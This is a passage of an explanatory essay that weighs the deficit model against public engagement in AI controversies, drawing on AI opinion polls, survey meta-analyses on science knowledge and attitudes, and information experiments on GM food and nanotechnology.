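# Does informing the public reduce opposition to AI, or does engagement change the technology?

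## The two claims and how to test them

For about forty years, governments, companies and scientists have argued over what to do when the public dislikes a new technology. Some think people object because they don't understand it, and that a good explanation will change their minds. Others think people often object for good reasons, and that the technology or the rules governing it should change in response. They have argued about nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology, and now about artificial intelligence (AI).

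### Public opinion on AI in 2026

In June 2026, 52% of US adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). When Pew first asked the question in 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited.

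In 2021 Pew worded the question slightly differently, giving a short definition and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to the notes to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The change probably accounts for little of the rise in concern, because concern was 38% in December 2022, with the new wording in place, one point above the 2021 figure. It jumped to 52% by the following summer and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30 it kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

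Other polls give different percentages but also find more negative than positive views of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found this in all five US surveys it compared, each of which used a random sample. When pollsters leave out a middle answer, more people choose a positive or negative one. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos left it out in October 2026, and 57% of their respondents called AI bad for society while 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

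Attitudes to AI vary by country. In a 32-country survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in 2026, 50% of people on average said AI products made them nervous and 51% said the products excited them. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) places Britain clearly among the more nervous countries, at 62% nervous and 29% excited, along with the United States and other English-speaking countries.

### The deficit model

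Social scientists coined the term "deficit model" in the 1980s to criticize the view that public opposition to a technology comes mainly from lack of knowledge and that supplying the knowledge will end it. Scientific bodies were then pressing for more public education. In a 1985 report, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called public understanding of science vital to a nation's well-being and competitiveness, and told scientists that promoting it was part of their job. Academics now rarely treat ignorance as the main cause of opposition. The assumption remains common among scientists and in science communication, according to *The Deficit Model and the Forgotten Moral Values*, a philosophical paper that uses GM crops as its main example.

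The model assumes that the public dislikes the technology, that the public knows little about it, that this ignorance causes the dislike, and that one-way communication from experts will remove both. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

The claim that people know little about AI is true in the sense that AI engineers know more about it than most other people do. But this gap can explain an objection only if the missing knowledge bears on that objection. Suppose a nurse objects to her hospital selling patient records to an AI developer. She needs to know the terms of the sale, and she may know those better than the developer's engineers. A lesson on how neural networks learn would teach her something new without changing her objection.

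People who know little about a technology may also oppose it for other reasons. *The Deficit Model and the Forgotten Moral Values* cites a 1999 study by George Gaskell and colleagues, which found that Europeans knew more about genetic modification than Americans but accepted GM crops less. Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little about causes, but a simple version of the deficit model would predict more acceptance in Europe. The paper's own explanation is moral disagreement. Two people may accept the same estimate of a risk and still disagree about whether anyone should have to bear it.

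The last step in the argument, that informing people reduces their opposition, may fail. Someone who distrusts a company may discount even accurate information from it, or she may believe the information and become more worried. For example, a chatbot user who learns that the provider stores her conversations knows more and has a reason to object.

This doesn't mean that knowledge has no effect, and critics of the model sometimes rely on it without noticing. If they say that distrust explains opposition because it makes people reject correct information, they are still attributing opposition to a lack of information. The paper also points out that researchers usually ask why opponents are opposed and seldom ask why supporters are in favour, although an enthusiast may know just as little.

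### Literacy as a remedy for distrust

Current AI policy contains a good deal of this thinking, usually mixed with other ideas, and Canada is a clear example. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which the government published in June 2026, notes that the country ranked 44th of 47 on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI. It concludes that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on wider use, and calls closing the literacy gap "the foundation on which everything else depends". The government promised free training for all Canadians. At the launch, Mark Carney spoke of building trust so that people could use the technology "safely and with confidence" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026).

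The strategy goes beyond a pure deficit model. It includes new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a commitment that citizens and workers should help shape how AI is used. But the government has already chosen adoption as the aim, and wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy presents distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

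Companies make similar arguments. After acknowledging that trust was a separate, unresolved problem, the software firm SAS wrote in *Interpreting AI* (March 2026) that the gap in adoption "also reflects a lack of AI literacy". In *Public trust in human rights and AI*, published a month earlier on the website of the British technology trade body techUK, Burgess (2026) linked record-low trust to the public equating AI with chatbots.

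Andrew Charlton, an Australian minister, interpreted the same international study differently from the Canadians. In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, he reported that only 24% of Australians had received any AI training and that only 30% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country in the study. He said Australians feel technology "is being done to them rather than for them", and that until someone shows them who gains from AI, "scepticism is not irrational". He proposed conditions for the industry rather than more training, such as requiring data centre developers to bring their own renewable power and pay for their grid connections. The two governments had similar figures for low training and low trust but disagreed about what they meant, and the figures alone don't show which interpretation is right.

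Some in the industry also doubt that better messaging will be enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the public's negative view "a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. In the longer statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he doubted that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would win people back.

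### The rival claim

If at least some objections have merit, organisers should expect contact with the public to change the technology, its uses or the rules on it, and should not look only for changes in the public. The World Economic Forum's *Why public uncertainty is a defining challenge of the AI era* (2025) makes both claims. It recommends clearer explanation, on the grounds that people fear a system less when it is less mysterious. It then recommends giving people "a say in design, deployment and oversight".

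"Public engagement" covers both, since it means any organised contact between the public and those who make or govern a technology. Its forms differ in how much influence they give the public. A leaflet or a literacy course is one-way communication. In a consultation, officials collect opinions and then make the decision themselves. In deliberation, members of the public learn about an issue, hear opposing arguments and work together towards a judgement.

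The timing of engagement matters as much as its form. Upstream engagement takes place before the main research, investment and regulatory choices. Britain's GM Nation? debate of 2003 came long after companies had developed the crops it covered. Early in a technology's development, more remains to be decided, but participants have fewer facts about what the technology will do.

Many organisers of deliberation use a mini-public, a small group of residents, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. A mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations is a citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings and moderated discussion, and survey them again to measure how their opinions changed.

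The claim that engagement changes the technology can fail too. An organiser can run a careful assembly and ignore everything it recommends. A technology can also change without organised engagement, because residents sue, workers strike or customers stop buying. The claim is also partly moral, since someone may think that people deserve a say over a technology that affects them even if their say changes very little.

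### Four kinds of opposition

"Opposition" to AI or "distrust" of it can mean any of four attitudes, which people combine freely, but both sides tend to write as if there were only one.

Some people are unwilling to use AI. In Britain, 42% of adults deliberately limit their use, most often because of worries about privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Others think AI is bad for society, like the 57% in the October poll. Others oppose a particular use or site. In the same poll, about two-thirds opposed new data centres in the United States, and more opposed one in their own community. Finally, people may support restricting or slowing AI as a whole. The nearest recent figure is from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reported that 64% of US adults hold that view, though people can hold it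 without supporting a specific law.

Many people who use AI also worry about it. In December 2025 the research company Verian surveyed a random-sample panel in Britain and found that 69% of adults used AI tools and 75% were concerned about irresponsible use of AI (*Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, 2026). Even if every non-user was concerned, at least 44% of adults must have both used AI and been concerned. According to Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, about half of Generation Z in the United States use generative AI every week, but the generation is growing more sceptical of it. In the spring of 2026, graduating students booed speakers who praised AI.

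A person can consistently use AI every day and want the law to restrict it. A translator may use AI because her competitors do and her clients expect the lower price. If she alone stops, she loses the work and the market stays as it is. Only a rule that binds everyone could change what worries her, much as a driver can want stricter exhaust limits without giving up the car. Many people also doubt that they have a choice. In the King's College London survey, 70% of the British adults thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. Half of the respondents to the October poll said that AI was good for them personally, which is consistent with 57% calling it bad for society, since the two questions are about different people.

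The distinction matters for the deficit model because training may make someone more willing to use a chatbot without changing her views on data centres or regulation. A company that wants customers could call that a success, but a government that hoped to reduce support for restrictions could not.

### Five questions for any public exercise

Officials can call almost anything engagement, from a website form to a month of hearings. Five questions help distinguish exercises that could have changed a decision from those that could only explain it or make it look better.

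1. **When did it take place?** After a government has signed the contracts, participants can do little more than suggest adjustments.
2. **Who framed the question?** Whoever picks the topic and writes the briefing papers decides which worries count as relevant.
3. **Was "no" a possible answer?** People asked how their hospital should use AI have no place to record that it should not.
4. **Who had to reply?** A named body that must answer in public has to give reasons for refusing. Without one, a recommendation can simply disappear.
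5. **What changed?** The test is uptake, meaning a traceable change in a design, a budget, a rule or a decision that follows from what the public said.

Canada's government received more than 11,000 submissions before it published its strategy, and the responsible minister wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices". The submissions came early enough that they could have influenced the strategy, but their number only measures how many people and groups took part. To show that the submissions changed the strategy, someone would have to find a commitment that officials added, dropped or rewrote because of what they had read.

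### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys measure how common a view is and whether it correlates with other things, such as knowledge of AI. Researchers either test that knowledge with factual questions (measured knowledge) or ask people how much they know (self-rated knowledge), and the two can give different results. Surveys are weak evidence about causes. If people who know more about AI like it better, knowledge may have won them over, or they may have read more about AI because they already liked it. Wording also affects answers, so a change over time is most informative when the pollster has kept the question the same.

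Information experiments test whether information changes people's views. Researchers give randomly chosen participants some information, give the others none or something unrelated, and then compare the two groups' views. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the information. The weakness of these experiments is that their conditions differ from those of a national campaign. Participants usually read a short text because researchers asked them to, and answer questions a few minutes later. A campaign has to reach people who are busy, who may distrust the sender, and who will soon hear opposing arguments.

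Neither method can show whether a government changed a law because of what the public wanted. That requires case histories, built from records of debates, official replies and later decisions. But in a single case, it is hard to know what would have happened without public pressure. When a company withdraws a product after protests, the protests may have forced it out, or sales may already have been poor. A case is more convincing when the order of events fits, the decision-makers gave public pressure as their reason at the time, and a similar project that met no resistance went ahead.

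## What surveys show about knowledge and attitudes

If the deficit model is right, people who know more about a technology should, on average, like it more. Since the late 1980s, social scientists have tested this by giving people a short science quiz, asking their opinions, and checking whether higher scorers are more favourable.

### The average link

People who know more about science tend to view it more favorably, but only slightly. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys run in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Many of the surveys covered more than one area of science, so the paper has 499 separate estimates of how closely knowledge and attitudes are related.

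They held age, sex and education constant in each estimate, because otherwise a link between knowledge and attitudes might only show that graduates know more science and also like it more. They also used the original survey answers instead of averaging published results, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link than those that don't.

The weighted average coefficient was 0.08 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the quiz, which is better than about 84% of people, is 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than an average scorer of the same age, sex and education. If opinions follow a bell curve, this puts her at about the 53rd percentile of favourability, against the 50th for the average scorer.

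Even if the link between knowledge and attitudes came entirely from knowledge changing people's minds, teaching would win few people over. In a country split evenly between supporters and opponents, raising everyone's knowledge by a full standard deviation would raise support to about 53%. The quizzes were short and crude, and errors in measuring knowledge make the link look weaker than it is, but even a link twice as strong would raise support to only 56%.

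The link is small but holds up when missing surveys are allowed for. When the researchers added 200 imaginary results of zero, the average fell to 0.05 and remained statistically significant. The link did not change with the year of the survey, and differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Allum and colleagues found no effect of national income, although some earlier researchers had argued that the link weakens as countries grow rich, because people come to take science for granted and question it more. The link was slightly stronger in countries where more young people went to university.

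### Which knowledge, and attitudes to what

The link between knowledge and attitudes varied more by subject than by country. Some surveys tested general science, with true-or-false statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves". Others tested biology and genetics, asking for instance whether only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. The opinion questions covered science in general, GM food, nuclear power, genetic medicine and environmental science.

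Allum and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a starting figure of 0.136, which is the link between general science knowledge and attitudes to science in general. The model then adds or subtracts an amount for each change of subject. Moving from attitudes to science in general to attitudes to GM food takes away 0.105:

0.136 − 0.105 = 0.031

People who do well on a general science quiz are therefore hardly any more favourable to GM food than people who do badly. Replacing the general quiz with the biology quiz takes away another 0.051, but the model adds back 0.093 when a biology quiz and GM food opinions occur together:

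0.136 − 0.105 − 0.051 + 0.093 = 0.073

The same sums for environmental science complete the picture.

| Attitudes to | Link with general science knowledge | Link with knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.136 | 0.085 |
| GM food | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Environmental science | −0.027 | 0.119 |

Allum and colleagues concluded that knowledge matters more when it concerns the technology in question. The GM food figures fit this, since the link between knowledge and attitudes more than doubles when the quiz covers biology. But that link is still only about half the 0.136 found between general knowledge and general attitudes, and a person who scores one standard deviation above average on the biology quiz would again reach only the 53rd percentile of favourability. The environmental figures fit less well, because knowledge of genes and cells predicts attitudes to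 environmental science better than it predicts attitudes to GM food, which the researchers found strange.

### Firmer views in both directions

An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Allum and colleagues describe a British study by Evans and Durant (1995), who found that people with more textbook knowledge were more favourable to science in general. The link varied for particular technologies, and people who knew more science were less favourable to morally contentious work such as human embryo research.

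Evans and Durant also grouped people by how much they knew and found that the more knowledgeable gave more consistent answers. Someone who has thought little about science may agree that it does more harm than good and, two questions later, agree that it makes life better. Someone who knows more is more likely to hold one view throughout, but that view could be for or against science. In 1992 Martin and Tait had found something similar for agricultural biotechnology, where high levels of knowledge went with both very positive and very negative attitudes.

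This is a more serious problem for the deficit model than the small average link. If a woman believes that an embryo has the same rights as a child, learning what researchers do to embryos gives her a better-informed reason to object. A neighbour who doesn't share that belief may learn the same facts and become more supportive of the research. Knowledge has affected both, but averaging their answers would show no link. Compatible with this, Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, found from survey data that knowledge clearly mattered to people's attitudes but interacted with other influences in ways the simple model leaves out.

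### People who overrate their knowledge

The best survey evidence for the deficit model concerns the strongest opponents of GM food. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked people how well they understood GM food and then tested them on statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". More than 2,000 adults in the United States and Europe took part, according to CU Boulder's press release, *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019). The most extreme opponents scored lowest and rated their own understanding highest.

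For most people, self-rated and measured knowledge rose together, but among strong opponents, those who claimed to know more knew less. Fernbach and colleagues got similar results with representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, and when they asked about gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering. They did not find the pattern for climate change, so it doesn't hold for everyone who rejects what scientists say.

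The study supports the claim that strong opponents of GM food lack knowledge, but it also suggests that lessons would have trouble reaching them, because people who believe they already understand a subject have little reason to sign up. The study does not establish that ignorance caused their opposition. They may have turned against GM food for other reasons and then read mainly its critics, picking up both mistakes and confidence. The study also describes the most extreme opponents, who may differ from the larger number with milder doubts.

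In a 2023 paper in PLOS Biology, Fonseca and colleagues used a survey of British adults to compare attitudes to genetics with people's confidence that they understood it. People strongly for or against genetics were surer that they understood the science than people with moderate views, but only the strongest supporters had the knowledge to justify their confidence. A survey that asks people how much they know, without testing them, would therefore class many people at both extremes as well informed.

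### Who wants to use AI

The results for AI appear to contradict each other. Most people expect those who understand AI to be keener on it. Tully, Longoni and Appel asked four groups about this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), and between 64% and 74% of each group expected it. All 36 senior executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

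In seven studies, the researchers then found the opposite. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions on how AI works, where companies use it and what rules apply. One study asked 1,006 people, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, whether they would prefer a human or an AI system to do tasks such as writing a funny story or planning a date. Their preference for the human was a tenth of a point higher on a seven-point scale for each additional correct answer. In other studies, undergraduates with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments, and online participants with lower scores reported using AI more often in the previous six months.

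Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may think it needs a sense of humour to tell a joke, so its jokes seem magical. People who know that it works by finding patterns in text are less impressed. People with lower scores did rate AI as more magical, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater interest. But people with higher scores were keener on AI for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

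Careless answers may explain part of the result. Someone who clicks at random does badly on the test and also gives ratings that average near the middle of the scale, which looks like enthusiasm for AI if most people prefer a human. In the study of undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check. The result held when the researchers excluded those students, and several of the other studies screened out people who failed such a check at the start.

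The weakest of the seven studies compared 27 countries and also linked higher literacy to lower receptivity. Its literacy score came from job titles, programming activity and online courses, so it is a better measure of the size of a country's AI workforce than of what ordinary people know. The link also shrank by about 40% when the researchers accounted for each country's level of development.

Unwillingness to use AI is only one form of opposition. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more receptive to AI products, but they also thought AI less capable and were more afraid that it would harm humanity. If these links were causal, teaching such people about AI would calm their fears, as the deficit model predicts, but also make them less interested in using it. The second effect would work against the Canadian government's goal of increasing both trust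 and use through training. Tully and colleagues warn that attempts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal.

### When people rate their own AI literacy

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, found that people with higher AI literacy were more accepting of such agents. In April 2026 they described chatbots and robots to 200 US adults, recruited online, in situations that call for some social skill, such as noticing that someone is overwhelmed with work and suggesting a break, or monitoring a hospital patient's emotional state and alerting the staff. Participants said whether they would seek out each service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others.

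On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to seek out the services was 0.45 among the quarter of participants with the lowest literacy and 0.72 among the quarter with the highest. The wish to avoid the services was 0.44 in the lowest quarter and 0.24 in the highest. More literate participants were also gladder that others could have the services. These links remained after the researchers accounted for how often people already used chatbots and robots.

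This result may differ from Tully and colleagues' because the studies measured knowledge differently. Instead of testing people, Mathur and colleagues asked them to rate themselves on statements about, for instance, their ability to use AI tools and choose the right one for a task. Someone who rates herself highly has probably had good experiences with AI, so the score may partly measure liking for it. The type of task can't easily explain the difference, because noticing distress is the sort of human-seeming task for which Tully and colleagues' more knowledgeable participants preferred a person.

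The questions and the participants differed too. Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume that the agent would perform at least as well as an average human, while Tully and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between an AI system and a person. Half of the 200 participants used a chatbot every day, compared with 24% of US adults in a national survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same people both a test and a self-rating, then ask them the same questions about AI.

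People who say they know more about AI can be both more excited and more concerned about it. In March 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked 1,397 US adults, chosen by random dialling, how much they felt they knew about AI. Of those who said "a great deal", 44% were very or somewhat excited about it, compared with 12% of those who said "hardly anything". But 50% of the first group were also very concerned, compared with 31% of the second. Only 14% of the sample claimed to know a great deal, so the figures for that group could be off by around nine points either way, but chance would not easily produce gaps this large.

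People who claimed more knowledge were also more critical of those leading AI development. Asked whether these leaders represented their interests, 64% of people who said they knew a great deal answered no, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the second group, 69% said they didn't know enough to judge. As in the older British research, people who claimed to know more were more likely to have a definite opinion, and here it was often negative.

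Support for regulation may not follow the same pattern as use or sentiment. Quinnipiac broke down responses to its question about regulation by education, but not by knowledge of AI. Among employed people, 50% of those with a four-year degree used AI in their jobs, compared with 22% of those without one. Yet 80% of all graduates said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 71% of non-graduates. Education is not the same as knowledge of AI, but graduates were more likely to say they knew a good amount or more about it.

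### More use, worse opinions

Opinion of AI in the United States has recently worsened as its use has spread, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity made people favourable. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of adults who said they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

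Pew Research Center's surveys also found widespread use alongside pessimism. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group.

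About 60% of chatbot users, or three in ten US adults, said that chatbots helped their productivity. Only 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt it. But people who find a chatbot useful at work learn little from that about how AI will affect the labour market.

Acceptance also fell in Switzerland after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Each time, they asked respondents how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including choosing job applicants to interview, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who thought only humans should make such decisions rose from 18% to 26%.

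By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. However, the decisions in the survey had little to do with chatbots. Many people may already have disliked the idea of software deciding on prisoners' release but had no reason to think about it until AI was in the news. Baumann and colleagues also questioned a new sample the second time, so they could measure a change in the population but could not tell which people had changed their minds or whether those people had tried ChatGPT.

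### Learning, time and hidden causes

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) only partly supports the idea that people turn against AI as they learn about it, which would be the deficit model in reverse. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, drew that conclusion from the Gallup poll because self-rated knowledge and negative opinion had both risen. The share of US adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Opinion therefore improved and then returned to about its 2023 level, while AI spread throughout.

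Knowledge of AI and worry about it can rise over the same period without being related. Between 2025 and 2026 Americans also saw news about job losses, data centres and electricity bills, which may have made some of them more worried without teaching them anything new about AI itself. To show that learning changed opinion, pollsters would have to follow the same people over time and find that opinions changed more among those who learned more.

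A link between knowledge and attitudes within a single survey is just as hard to interpret, since enthusiasts may read more about AI. Worried people may also read more, which would help explain why so many of the people who told Quinnipiac's pollsters they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned. In either case, the attitude came before the knowledge, so teaching people about AI would not reproduce the link.

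Education can also be a misleading measure of how knowledge affects attitudes. In the second Swiss survey, people with a university degree were more accepting of AI decisions than people with other advanced qualifications. But familiarity with digital terms such as "phishing" and "cache" made no significant difference once Baumann and colleagues controlled for education and other characteristics. A degree brings higher pay and often a more secure job along with knowledge, and any of these might make someone more relaxed about AI, so a training course that supplies only knowledge might not have the same effect.

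A general outlook on science may also explain some of the links between knowledge and attitudes. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity, and was among the leading predictors in every country. People with that outlook are likely to learn more science and to welcome AI, so a survey would find the two together even if neither caused the other.

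Trust can affect attitudes to AI in opposite directions. A person who trusts her government may welcome AI because she expects officials to control it. Flanders and Nungsari also discuss people who distrust officials and may welcome AI as a cleaner replacement for them. Their data could not show which explanation was correct. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and concluded that trust depends on the institution and the use as well as on the technology. A patient may accept AI diagnosis, for example, because she trusts the hospital. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys and only 12% used survey experiments, so most of this research can find a link between trust and attitudes but cannot show whether trust causes them.

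Allum and colleagues controlled for age, sex and education but not for trust, so part of their 0.08 may come from people who trust scientists and therefore both listen to them and approve of their work. Trust probably doesn't account for all of it, because Priest (2001) controlled for trust in institutions in the United States and still found that people who knew more about genetics were more supportive of biotechnology.

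## Experiments that informed people about GM food and nanotechnology

In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) taught genetics to American students for three weeks and found that the students came to like GM food more. Of the information experiments on GM food, this one is the most favourable to the deficit model.

### Three weeks of lessons

The researchers recruited 231 undergraduates, who earned extra course credit, and told them the study was about online learning. In the first week, the students answered questions about GM food. For the next three weeks, a randomly chosen group watched videos and read infographics about genes, DNA and how scientists modify them. The others had lessons of the same style on nutrition and metabolism. Each weekly session took about 20 minutes, and in the fifth week everyone answered the first week's questions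 again.

| Average score | GM lessons, week 1 | GM lessons, week 5 | Nutrition lessons, week 1 | Nutrition lessons, week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to GM food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk of GM food | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

By the fifth week, the average student in the GM group was 0.41 standard deviations more favourable than the average student in the nutrition group, and so more favourable than about two-thirds of that group. The average student in the GM group also saw less risk. At the end of each session, the students read about a different GM food and said how willing they would be to eat it. The two groups gave similar answers in the first week, but the GM group was more willing from the second week onwards.

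McPhetres and colleagues think the lessons worked because they took no position on whether GM food was safe or good and told students to make up their own minds. In earlier experiments by Lynn Frewer and colleagues, people read that GM food carried little risk or brought benefits, and their attitudes became more polarised.

The lessons may have affected students' attitudes in ways other than by teaching them facts. In McPhetres and colleagues' survey of 677 Americans, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the same GM quiz were 0.22 standard deviations more favourable to GM food, controlling for general science knowledge, religiosity and other characteristics. The two groups of students ended about half a standard deviation apart on the quiz. Based on the survey, we would expect a gap in attitudes of about 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 standard deviations, but the actual gap was nearly four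 times as large.

This may be partly because the quiz missed much of what the students learned. But three weeks of calm videos could also make GM food seem ordinary, whatever facts they contain, and after the lessons students may guess which answers the researchers hope for. The students also took a reaction-time test of whether they associated GM food with pleasant or unpleasant words. Its results are harder to adjust on purpose, and they showed no change, though McPhetres and colleagues point out that it may not have measured the right attitudes.

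The students who knew least at the start learned the most. Understanding also improved in *Modifying Knowledge, Emotions, and Attitudes Regarding Genetically Modified Foods* (2016) among the half of 322 college students who read a single text correcting common misconceptions about GM food. So the extreme opponents in Fernbach and colleagues' surveys, who overrated their own understanding, may be harder to get into a lesson than to teach.

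McPhetres and colleagues also checked whether the lessons changed attitudes less among students who were religious, preferred natural food or disliked GM food at the start. They found no such difference, but they had not designed the study to detect one. They last measured attitudes about a week after the final lesson, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

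In the mid-2000s, polls on nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed to support the deficit model. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about the technology, but those who had heard of it mostly liked it. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as people learned more.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on 1,862 US adults from a commercial survey panel, weighted to match the population. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs. One listed possible benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. In the other, they read that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some materials might harm people who inhaled them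 and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a four-point scale where a higher score is more favourable.

The extra paragraphs made no difference on average. People who read them scored 2.65 and people who read only the definition scored 2.66. Among people who had previously heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the group optimists expected to win over, the average was 2.51 with or without the paragraphs.

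The researchers had also asked participants about their values. Some people are more individualist, wanting markets and private choices left alone, and others are more communitarian, putting the group's interests first. Some accept social hierarchy and others want more equality. Among hierarchical individualists, those who read the paragraphs were more favourable than those who did not (2.81 against 2.65). Among egalitarian communitarians, the readers were less favourable (2.57 against 2.73). Braman and colleagues use the term "cultural cognition" for the way people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. They published the experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

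After reading the paragraphs, both groups leaned slightly towards thinking that the benefits were greater, though they differed by 0.24 on a four-point scale. Among people who did not read them, the groups differed by 0.08 in the unexpected direction, a gap that chance could explain. The estimates are imprecise because the 350 readers were divided among four combinations of values, with fewer than 90 in each on average. The experiment is better evidence that balanced information fails to increase support than that it divides a society.

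People could have reasoned well and still produced this result. Whether benefits "outweigh" risks is partly a question of values, so readers who agreed on every fact could still answer differently if some cared more about privacy. To show that values had distorted factual beliefs, the researchers would have had to ask separate factual questions, such as how likely the particles are to harm the lungs.

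Among participants in the study who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits were greater than its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, and learning about nanotechnology cannot have caused that. Something else probably made them both less worried and more likely to read about new technology. Braman and colleagues found that men, white people, people with more education and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology.

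### Facts, frames and motivated reasoning

People often judge new information by whether it supports an opinion they already hold, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. For example, a man who dislikes GM crops may look hard for flaws in a study that finds them safe, but accept a study that finds harm without checking how many animals the researchers tested. After reading both, he may be more certain of his opinion than before.

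In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported experiments on opinions about GM food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy and electronics. They tested frames, which are arguments that direct attention to one side of an issue, such as the price of energy or the danger to health. Some frames cited factual evidence and others did not. Adding facts did little to make a frame more persuasive, and facts influenced opinion no more than people's values did.

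They also followed opinions over time and found that once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted later facts in its favour. If this holds more widely, when a government explains a technology only after a controversy has started, many people will read the explanation as confirmation of what they already think.

It can be reasonable to doubt a surprising study. Someone who has read ten good studies that point one way should be suspicious of an eleventh that points the other way. The suspicion is unreasonable, and counts as motivated reasoning, when it comes from a wish to keep an opinion rather than from the evidence for that opinion. It is hard to tell from a survey answer which of these is the reason.

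The American students may have been easier to influence because McPhetres and colleagues taught them how scientists modify a gene, which is not an argument for or against GM food, and so avoided the subject on which people take sides. Braman and colleagues' text described benefits and risks, and Druckman and Bolsen's frames presented arguments. The students also had about an hour of lessons in all, far longer than it takes to read two paragraphs. Because the experiments differ in subject, length and participants, they cannot show which of these differences mattered.

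### Labels in Vermont

Opposition to GM food fell in Vermont after shops began to label it, although the labels did not explain genetics. Vermont's law took effect on 1 July 2016 and required packages to carry a notice such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law replaced it within the month, but the labels stayed on many packages. Scientific bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science had opposed mandatory labels, and many people worried that shoppers would read them as a warning.

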